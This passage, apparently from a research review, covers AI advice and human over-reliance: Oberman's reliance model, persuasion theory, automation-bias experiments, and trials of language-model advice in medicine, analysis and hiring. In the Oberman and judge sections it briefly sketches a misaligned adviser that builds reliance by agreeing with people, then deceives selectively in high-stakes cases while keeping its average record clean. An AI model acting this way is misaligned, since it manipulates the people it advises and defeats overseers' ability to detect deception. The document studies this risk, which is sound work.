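The listeners so far have considered every message on its merits. The mathematician Adam Oberman drops that assumption. In the model that Oberman (2026) sets out in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, published in August, a person simply follows the advice some of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The share of the time that they follow it is their reliance, ε, and it changes from one round of advice to the next:

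ε(*t*+1) = (1 − δ)ε(*t*) + η(1 − ε(*t*))

Here *t* counts rounds. In each round a fraction δ of the existing reliance fades, while the advice converts a fraction η of the remaining independence into reliance. Oberman gives the example of a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking. A year later the driver follows the route turn by turn and couldn't reconstruct it alone.

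With η = 0.01 and no decay, reliance that starts from zero is 1% after one round and about 10% after ten, and it passes one half after 69 rounds. For somebody who asks once every working day, that is about 14 weeks. If δ is also 0.01, reliance reaches only 38% after 69 rounds and levels off at η/(η + δ), which is one half. These values are illustrative, and η in a real office might be far higher or lower.

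Reliance in this model is the switch rate, the chance that a person adopts advice they would otherwise have rejected. Measuring the agreement rate instead would make growth in reliance look small. If an official's own judgment matches the advice in 80% of cases, then as reliance rises from zero to one half, the agreement rate rises only from 80% to 90%.

Advice can also build reliance when it recommends what the person was already going to do. An adviser could therefore gain influence in cases where it agrees with the person, and use that influence later in a case that matters to its own aims. Oberman shows that an adviser rewarded by approval can gain from building reliance in long relationships, if people who rely on it more also rate the same answers more highly.

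A person can lose control in this model without coming to any harm. Suppose someone chooses each day between a valuable task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and would always choose the valuable one without advice. At a reliance of one half, a hostile adviser could cut their average to 0.5, while a kind one would keep recommending the valuable task and their average would stay at 1. With either adviser, they can guarantee themselves only 0.5. Oberman cites Pettit's account of domination on this point, and the example quantifies that domination.

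The model's main weakness is that reliance never depends on the quality of the advice. Most people would surely trust an assistant less after it gave them bad advice. Oberman leaves this out deliberately, because he wants results that hold however poor the advice is, and calls his rule a caricature. The model also leaves out people who learn from advice without following it, such as a driver who sees an odd detour on the screen, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. It describes how control could pass to the adviser when a person has stopped thinking about the advice, but it doesn't establish how often people stop thinking about it.

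### Which assumptions real overseers meet

The models reach such different conclusions largely because they assume different listeners:

| | Crawford and Sobel | Kamenica and Gentzkow | Oberman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adviser chooses | What to say | What to investigate | How strongly to build reliance |
| Listener knows the adviser's aims | Yes | Yes | Makes no difference |
| Listener weighs each message | Yes | Yes | No |
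| Listener has other sources | No | Not in the main example | Only their own plan |

Judges know what prosecutors want, and ministers can usually guess what a lobbyist wants. But users of a language model generally don't know whether it is biased toward a particular answer to their question, and its developers may not know either.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank whose official report is sometimes replaced by whatever message a political leader wants, and the firms reading it can't tell when this has happened. In the judge's case, suppose that nine advisers in ten tell her the truth and the tenth always recommends conviction. She knows these proportions but can't tell the advisers apart. When she hears "guilty", the probability of guilt is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 81%, so she convicts. The tenth adviser therefore gets a conviction in every one of its cases, although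 70% of those defendants are innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow's ceiling still holds for the ten advisers taken together, but the tenth adviser's own conviction rate exceeds it.

A judge who saw many cases from the same adviser would eventually notice that it never recommended an acquittal. A misaligned adviser that expected this could behave honestly in ordinary cases and save its false recommendations for the few that mattered most to it. Records of its average performance would then show very little sign of the deception.

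Suspicion has drawbacks as well. Blume and colleagues describe Morgan and Stocken's (2003) variant of the budget problem, in which the listener isn't sure whether the adviser is biased. An unbiased adviser can then convey the exact figure only when it is low enough, because an adviser who might be seeking more money is most believable when recommending less.

Both of the older models assume a listener who pays enough attention to work out what each message implies, given who sent it and why. This is the assumption most likely to fail in offices. Skitka's students often skipped a far simpler check, and an official with 30 seconds per case cannot do that calculation. Such an official is much closer to the person in Oberman's model than to Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge.

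A bail judge has more sources of information than the older models allow for, but sources that look separate may not be. In the Mims case, the prosecutor had reviewed the same faulty assessment as the judge. Consulting several advisers works best when their biases are small and point in opposite directions, according to *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017), but even then the listener doesn't learn everything. An official who checks one language model against another may get two advisers biased in the same direction, particularly if their developers trained them on similar material.

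An overseer who knows the adviser's aims, reads carefully and has independent evidence can therefore keep most of the control. A judge hearing a prosecutor comes fairly close to meeting these three conditions. An official who puts routine questions to a language model and has no time to look elsewhere may meet none of them, and the reassuring result about budgets does not cover that case.

All three models also assume that the listener never changes, except by growing more reliant. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and this knowledge stops the prosecutor from getting everyone convicted. A judge who had relied on an adviser for ten years might know that figure only from the adviser. Oberman likewise measures losses against what the person could do alone on the first day, and acknowledges that this ability will decline with disuse. Someone who stopped following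 the advice would then have a worse plan of their own to fall back on than they had at the start.

The listener's goals stay fixed too. The budget official always wants to match the programme's needs, but months of advice could change the official's view of what counts as a need. Oberman leaves such changes to future work. He cites the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued in 1974 that power can include shaping what people want, in which case they don't complain about the result.

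## Experiments with decision aids before language models

How much control an adviser gains depends on how carefully people weigh its advice. Psychologists were measuring this decades before language models, using much simpler software such as cockpit monitors, forecasting formulas and risk scores. Much of this work is dated, since the software and people's experience of it have both changed, but most current ideas about over-reliance come from it.

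### Following a monitor without trusting it

The flight-simulator experiment in Skitka's NASA report also appeared in a journal article, *Does automation bias decision-making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). Students with a monitor that sometimes failed made many errors of both omission and commission. According to the article's abstract, students without the monitor did better, but this is true only of the events where the monitor failed.

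These students underrated the monitor, yet they followed most of its false instructions. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but Skitka reports that students put both figures at about 82%. Students who felt that the monitor let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of commission, with a correlation of 0.66 among 39 students. They answered that question after flying, so some may have been rationalising what they had done. Still, the results suggest that warning people that a system is fallible won't necessarily make them check it.

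Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a related test in which professional pilots did no better. Before a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the warning display showed a false fire message, virtually all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

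Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots explaining their decisions also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. Staff asked whether they checked a recommendation may therefore give an honest but wrong answer.

### How far advice moves an estimate

Other experiments measured influence by the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the gap between a person's first guess and the advice that the person closes when revising. Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds and then sees advice of 163 pounds. The weight of advice is 6/20, or 0.30, if they revise their guess to 149, and 9/20, or 0.45, if they revise it to 152.

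Those two weights are the averages that Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found among 202 people who judged such a photograph. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the truth. Some read that it came from other people and moved 0.30 of the way, while others read that it came from an algorithm and moved 0.45 of the way. Because the advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses, both labels were true. The researchers repeated the comparison with less obviously mathematical questions:

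| What participants estimated | Weight given to "algorithm" | Weight given to "people" |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in the pop chart | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much one stranger would like another | 0.38 | 0.26 |

An average of 0.45 can result from very different behaviour. Everyone might move a little less than halfway towards the advice, or 45% of people might adopt it outright while the rest ignore it. The adviser has real authority over nobody in the first case and over nearly half the group in the second. Individual weights in the photograph task had a standard deviation of 0.37, so people didn't all respond alike.

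The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate the advice is. If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, each should average the two guesses, giving the other's guess a weight of 0.5. An average of several hundred guesses deserves a weight close to 1. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that an algorithm had based it on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the single person's advice an average weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. They relied more on the algorithm, but fell further short of the ideal weight with it. In both cases they kept most of the control over their estimates, which made the estimates less accurate than they could have been.

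### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Four years earlier, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had reported an apparently opposite result in *Algorithm Aversion*. Their participants forecast how well business students had done, or how many airline passengers had departed from each American state. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. Before choosing, some saw how the model's forecasts had turned out, some the human's, some both and some neither.

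In all four studies that varied whether people saw the model perform, those who had seen it were less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than they were. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the business students and 90–97% more for the airline passengers, and 83% of the participants who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. In the first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model, compared with $1.38 by betting on themselves.

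The effect varied in size. The difference between people who had seen both sets of results and people who had not seen the model's, expressed as a correlation, was about 0.38 in the first study and 0.12 in the first airline study. In that airline study, the difference was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better, but it was in a larger repetition. In the first study, confidence in the model fell from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale after people saw it perform, while their confidence in themselves hardly changed.

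Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone a track record. This time 88% of participants preferred the model to another participant, and 66% preferred it to themselves. The two papers are compatible, because people seem to start out fairly well disposed to algorithms and to go off them after seeing mistakes. They also favour their own judgment over a stranger's. (When Logg's team asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the experiment on romantic attraction, they expected aversion.)

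The two papers also tested different choices. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to rely entirely on either the model or a human forecaster, and choosing the model resembles giving it formal authority. Logg's participants mostly made the decision themselves and adjusted their answers after seeing advice. A county faces the first kind of choice when it decides whether to let software release defendants automatically. A judge who is shown a score but makes the ruling faces the second, and may never see the errors that put people off relying on a model.

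*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) also reports that people use imperfect algorithms more if they can slightly modify the forecasts. A limited right to override a system may therefore increase its influence by making people comfortable using it.

More recent work suggests that people's preference for AI or human judgement also depends on the kind of decision. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors, combined 442 results from 163 studies. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they favoured humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people favour AI, and therapy and job interviews as examples where they favour humans.

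By that account, people would be expected to resist software in bail and child protection, where individual circumstances matter a great deal, though officials handling other people's cases may feel differently from patients who want a human doctor for themselves. The preference for AI was also stronger in what people said than in what they did. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results on consumers and found a mild average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this aversion is changing rapidly and often reflects how researchers study it.

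### Risk scores in the laboratory

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) used a task that more closely resembled a decision courts make. They built a risk score from data on real defendants and recruited 554 people online. Each participant estimated how likely each of 25 defendants was to be arrested or miss court if released. Only some participants saw the score, so the others' estimates showed what people would have predicted without it.

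On average, the score moved people's estimates 61% of the way from the unaided group's prediction to its own. If the unaided group put a defendant's risk at 30% and the score's prediction was 50%, people who saw the score would estimate about 42% on average. Yet only 40.8% of the estimates made with the score matched it exactly. Measuring agreement therefore missed much of the score's influence in this experiment, which had eleven possible answers, though agreement can overstate influence when there are only two.

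The score improved participants' estimates, but they would have done better by copying it. Their false positive rate, the share of defendants they wrongly rated as more likely than not to fail, was 17.7% without the score and 14.8% with it, compared with 10.1% for the score alone. Participants could tell roughly how much the score had influenced them, but their opinions of its accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their cases. Participants who were more confident in their own predictions did worse.

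The score's influence also depended on the defendant's race. When the score indicated a higher risk than the unaided group had predicted, it moved estimates 68% of the way toward the score for black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When it indicated a lower risk, the two figures were nearly equal. This difference arose from how people used the score, so a developer who tested only the score would miss it.

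In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) also asked laypeople to predict whether real defendants would reoffend, and machine advice changed only 7% of the predictions. This is much lower than Green and Chen's 61%, but the two figures measure different things. Someone who raises their estimate of a defendant's risk from 20% to 40% has changed it a lot, but would still predict that the defendant won't reoffend. Paying participants for accuracy did not make them more responsive to the advice, although paying them to follow it did.

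### Whether expertise protects people

Laypeople have little knowledge they could use to question a risk score. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assign standard cancer-risk categories to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI, and the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
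|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped radiologists much more when the suggestion was wrong, and made almost no difference when it was right. The very experienced radiologists still got only 46% of the cases with wrong suggestions right, though this figure is rough because there were only five of them. The gap between the two columns combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

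Experts can also give advice too little weight. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 American national-security professionals, who took little advice from either people or algorithms. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than those of laypeople, who had listened to it. This comparison rests on only three questions, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong.

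Both problems persist in more recent data. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical tasks. Clinicians and the AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the paper's index of the AI's influence on decisions never exceeded 0.27. With MRI scans, the main problem was that clinicians stuck to their own wrong answers. The odds of that were about seven times the odds that the AI corrected them.

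### Remedies that researchers have tested

Skitka tried several remedies in a second simulator experiment, with 144 students flying alone or in pairs. Some were told they could check the monitor's instructions, others were told they must, and others were taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Only the teaching about errors reduced errors of commission, and nothing reduced errors of omission. Students who received this teaching followed 43% of the false instructions, compared with 64% under the ordinary training, a sizeable difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Ordering people to verify, showing an on-screen reminder and adding a second crew member made no significant difference. The teaching prevented 1.25 errors per person on average, so rejecting just two more of the monitor's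 many correct instructions would have cancelled out the benefit.

Results on accountability are mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task with 52 students. A less reliable aid led to more identification errors, except among students whom the experimenters held accountable. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people in general.

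Evidence is mixed on whether asking people to judge before they see the advice is an effective safeguard, and in Spillner and colleagues' experiment it backfired. Some of Green and Chen's participants judged first without being asked. Of the 156 who described their method, 58 formed a view before considering the score, while 79 started from the score and adjusted it. The two groups were equally accurate. People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the comparison gives no sign that judging first helps.

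Explaining a system's recommendations has also had disappointing results. In their 2025 review, Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Very technical or very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti favour designs that get people to check for themselves. They also cite earlier work in which people relied on automation more when its output was harder to verify, so making output easier to verify may help more than adding an explanation.

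A more insistent approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept the software's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested versions that made people wait for the advice, give their own answer before seeing it, or ask for it. These reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoyed effortful thinking. An office that adopted such a design would probably face pressure from staff to turn it off.

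Warnings might do less harm if they appeared only where the system was likely to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues (2025) found that warning and endorsement cues helped people adjust AI forecasts for unusual cases, according to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026). Such cues require software that can recognise an unusual case, so they do not help with errors that nobody anticipated.

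### From an hour in the laboratory to years in an office

In these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers and had often planted the errors themselves, so they could establish that advice caused a mistake, which is very hard to do in a courtroom. But planting errors also makes the numbers hard to apply to real work. Skitka's students met 12 failures in about 67 minutes of flying, or one every five or six minutes. An official may go weeks without seeing an obvious failure, and will probably be less alert when one comes.

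Other differences suggest that judges might rely on a score less than participants in the experiment did. Half of Green and Chen's participants finished within 12 minutes, surveys included, which leaves less than 30 seconds per defendant. Participants earned an average of $3.54 and would never meet anyone affected by their answers. A judge, who hears from both sides and has a reputation to protect, may examine a score more carefully. But a judge may also fear being blamed for releasing someone rated as dangerous, and that fear is hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

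A single session also can't test the assumption in Oberman's model that reliance grows with use. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in a forecasting model within 15 forecasts because they saw the true answer after each one. Without that feedback, reliance might rise for years, or staff might gradually learn a tool's weaknesses from colleagues and from cases that went wrong.

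## Experiments with language-model advice

The cockpit monitors and risk scores in the older experiments gave people a warning, a category or a number. A language model answers in fluent prose, usually with reasons. People could defer more to this kind of answer, because an argument is more persuasive than a bare figure, or less, because they can check the reasons.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. A direct test would show two groups the same recommendations but give reasons to only one. Most experiments measure how often people adopt a model's answers and what happens when those answers are wrong.

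### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles of a kind that often prompts a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could choose to consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

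In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who could use the chat opened it for slightly more than half the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 among people who had no chat.

The 80% is an agreement rate, so it overstates the model's influence. Many people would have made the same mistake alone, since those without the chat got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chat got 31.5% right when the model was wrong. The wrong advice therefore made wrong about 59% of the answers that would have been right, if the whole drop came from puzzles on which people opened the chat and they would otherwise have done as well as everyone else. By the same calculation, right advice corrected about 85% of the answers that would have been wrong.

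Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But anyone who gives an adviser some weight will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong. Someone who studied the explanation and found it convincing would produce the same data as someone who copied the answer. It was also reasonable for participants to trust the model at first, because they didn't know about the hidden instructions. Trusting it didn't lower their scores on average. They would have got about 51% of the puzzles right if the model had given equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

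In another of the experiments, with 450 people online, some participants had more reason to be careful because they earned a bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

| | Right without AI | Right when AI was right | Right when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Online, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Online, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

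Participants with the bonus and feedback rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% in the other online group. Yet wrong advice still cost them about 19 percentage points of accuracy, compared with about 12 in the other group. They were better at the puzzles to begin with, so they had more right answers to lose. (The online figures for unaided accuracy are rough, since each person solved only one puzzle without the chat.)

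Shaw and Nave also tested time pressure by giving some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Unaided accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%, but people consulted the chat no more often and followed its wrong answers at about the same rate. They may have had too little time to use it. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, where the AI gave only a number, the rate of automation bias also stayed at about 7% under time pressure, although the experts' estimates were worse in the cases where the bias occurred. So an official who has 30 seconds per case may decide badly without deferring to the AI more than usual.

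### Physicians and wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual resources. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

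Doctors who received error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the gap averaged over all six cases was 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18 for first-choice diagnosis. The flawed advice contained planted errors in only three of the six cases. If those errors did no harm in the other three, the gaps in the affected cases were about twice as large.

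Every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice, so the results don't establish whether an adviser that is wrong half the time is worse than having no adviser. Every doctor had also taken the course, which evidently didn't fully protect them from wrong advice but may have helped.

Errors that researchers plant may also be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used errors the model made itself. They built CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds, and ran it on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. CORA correctly answered about seven-eighths of the 192 questions for which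 three physicians rated the citations.

With CORA, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse. They adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions (64%) where it was right and they had been wrong, and gave up their own answer in 17 of the 48 (35%) where it was wrong and they had been right. They were therefore fairly good at telling good advice from bad. In this experiment, they lost more right answers by deferring too little (61) than by deferring too much (17).

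### Good advice that went unused

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested whether access to OpenAI's GPT-4 helped doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. Access made no significant difference to their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. Too little deference could also explain this result. If doctors don't ask for a model's answers or don't believe them, the model has little real authority, even when its answers are good.

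Later trials had better results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors working with AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone in either trial. They may have copied the AI, or they may have overridden it and been wrong about as often as they were right.

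The order of opinions mattered more in an experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Trainees were harder to mislead if they judged a classroom scenario before they saw the AI's recommendation. Spillner and colleagues found the opposite when people predicted which students would drop out. One possible explanation is that advice on an open-ended scenario can change what a reader notices, whereas a yes-or-no prediction leaves less room for that.

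Nearly all of this medical evidence comes from written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that few randomised studies have tested advice that arrives while a doctor is still questioning the patient. The doctor then has less time to check the advice, but can test it by asking the patient further questions.

### Whether reasons increase deference

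Chanda and colleagues asked each physician whether the sources that CORA cited supported its answer. The physicians' later decisions depended heavily on that judgment:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one of their own | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

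Relying on the citations was sensible, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought a source supported its answer and on 66% of the others. But it misled physicians when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. The effect of the citations is uncertain, since the researchers did not vary them at random. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. The second row also covers only 48 decisions.

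Advice without reasons can influence people just as much as advice with them. The mammogram readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment saw only a suggested category, and their accuracy fell sharply when that category was wrong. Physicians using CORA gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong in 2% of all decisions, compared with 7% for Rosbach's pathologists, who saw only a numerical estimate. This difference doesn't show that numbers alone are more persuasive than prose with citations, because both figures also depend on how often the adviser was wrong and how difficult the cases were.

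*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how doctors perceive language models, attributes much of their scepticism to the lack of visible evidence behind a diagnosis. It concludes that they are unlikely to accept a model's diagnosis in a high-risk case without a transparent justification. If so, a model that gives reasons, even poor ones, will have more real authority than one that doesn't.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some products show users these steps or a summary of them. The steps improve the answers, but they may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that text such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" makes a model look like a thinker to whom users could delegate a judgment. They do not claim that this alone produces deference. The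 user must also believe that the system knows better, since we recognise other people as thinkers and still wouldn't ask most of them to calculate a drug dose.

Lack and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and their practical conclusion, that people should be discouraged from asking models for reasons at all, seems too strong. The physicians in Chanda's study kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when a wrong answer came without convincing sources, which suggests that seeing weak support helped them resist it. A citation also differs from a model's account of its own thinking because the reader can look it up. Few people may do so, however. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people shown one of Google's AI summaries click through to check it.

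The reasons advisers give also affect which one people choose. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain and showed them three chatbots' advice on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. One chatbot recommended what the person's values favoured, for reasons the person shared. The second recommended the same thing for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite.

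Participants chose to ask the third chatbot 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. They may have wanted a challenge from a chatbot that seemed to understand them. This preference also suggests that an adviser can attract people by appealing to their values while steering them away from what those values would normally favour. The experiment didn't test whether participants would have taken the advice, and the researchers inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire rather than asking what each person would do.

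Participants were more cautious about giving a chatbot formal authority. When offered the same three chatbots for new tasks, they refused all three 12% of the time if they would only be consulting one, and 38% of the time if it would act for them. People this cautious about delegating could still pass a good deal of control to an adviser they only consult.

### Executives forecasting a share price

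In many business decisions, nobody can look up the right answer, and the usual alternative to asking AI is asking colleagues. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a 2025 experiment for Harvard Business Review that compared the two. More than 300 managers and executives saw a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and forecast the price a month ahead. Some then consulted a version of ChatGPT without live market data, while the others talked in small groups. Everyone then made a second forecast.

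Those who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, and those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion group's second forecasts proved more accurate.

The shift in forecasts is evidence of influence, because the researchers assigned people at random and the two groups started with similar expectations. The accuracy result is much weaker evidence, because all the forecasts were about one share on one date. If Nvidia had risen sharply that month, ChatGPT might have looked like an excellent adviser.

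In the experiment, ChatGPT also reportedly made executives overconfident. The evidence was that more of them gave forecasts with decimals, but they might have copied the decimals from ChatGPT. Without a record of what ChatGPT told each person, we can't calculate how much weight they gave to its advice.

### Analysts making judgment calls

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) measured influence without needing a right answer. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for a realistic statistical analysis. They had to make four decisions about the analysis and then recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. For each of the five choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know about the coin flip.

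In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the full paper on the trial, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time across the four analytical decisions. Because of the coin flip, they would have agreed with it half the time anyway. In the terms used earlier, *m* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.86, so the net switch rate is 72%. The agent changed about 36% of these decisions.

Its direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and might have been due to chance (*p* = 0.069). But the options the agent favoured in the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This exploratory analysis suggests that the agent influenced the outcome mainly through the choice of method. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor similarly gets his convictions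 by choosing the investigation. An organisation that reviewed only the final recommendation would miss most of this influence.

When the analysts later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, so somebody who read only their explanations would seldom learn that an AI had been involved. People usually explain a decision by giving their reasons and not where they heard them, so the analysts weren't necessarily hiding anything. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Some may have weighed the agent's case and agreed with it, which isn't deference. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along".

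Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and an analyst with no strong preference had little reason to resist. Still, even people who had already committed to one option were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent argued for the other. The trial compared the agent arguing one side with the agent arguing the other, so we don't know whether a confident human colleague would have had as much influence.

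### Whether stronger models change the result

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to a weaker or a stronger model. Several of the main results come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far behind the best current systems. In the experiments where researchers planted the errors, a better model would not have reduced their number, though it might have produced more convincing arguments for them.

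When Chanda and colleagues tested CORA without physicians, it answered 85.5% of 2,207 questions correctly with the model Gemma 3 and 93.0% with GPT-5. Switching from Gemma 3 to GPT-5 would therefore roughly halve the number of wrong answers physicians see.

Physicians would also give up half as many right answers if they stayed as sceptical as before. But if they abandoned their own answer in 70% of the cases where the advice was wrong, instead of 35%, they would lose as many right answers as before. They would probably still be more accurate overall, because they would also accept more good advice, but they would catch far fewer of the remaining errors.

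Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the principal studies less as the agent becomes better informed, predicts this shift. To test this, an experiment would have to let people get used to a very reliable language model before it made a mistake. Shaw and Nave's participants had only seven puzzles, and Chanda's physicians had 16 questions.

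## Experiments with slanted advice

In the experiments described so far, the errors in the advice were mostly accidental, or researchers had planted them without favouring any side. An adviser with its own aims would push in one direction, so its effects would add up across cases. Researchers have recently built such advisers for several experiments.

### A hiring tool that preferred one race

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen job applicants. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and these four were equally well qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

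Participants handled the first vacancy without advice. For the other three, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI tool that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias copied the racial preferences of three real language models, or reversed them. The severely biased tool recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. After exclusions, 1,526 decisions remained. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

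| Tool's bias | How often the tool favoured white candidates | How often participants chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate, against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe, against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed the severe bias about 85% of the time for badly paid jobs. By the earlier formula, the net switch rate under severe bias was about 81% for well-paid jobs and between 67% and 74% for badly paid ones.

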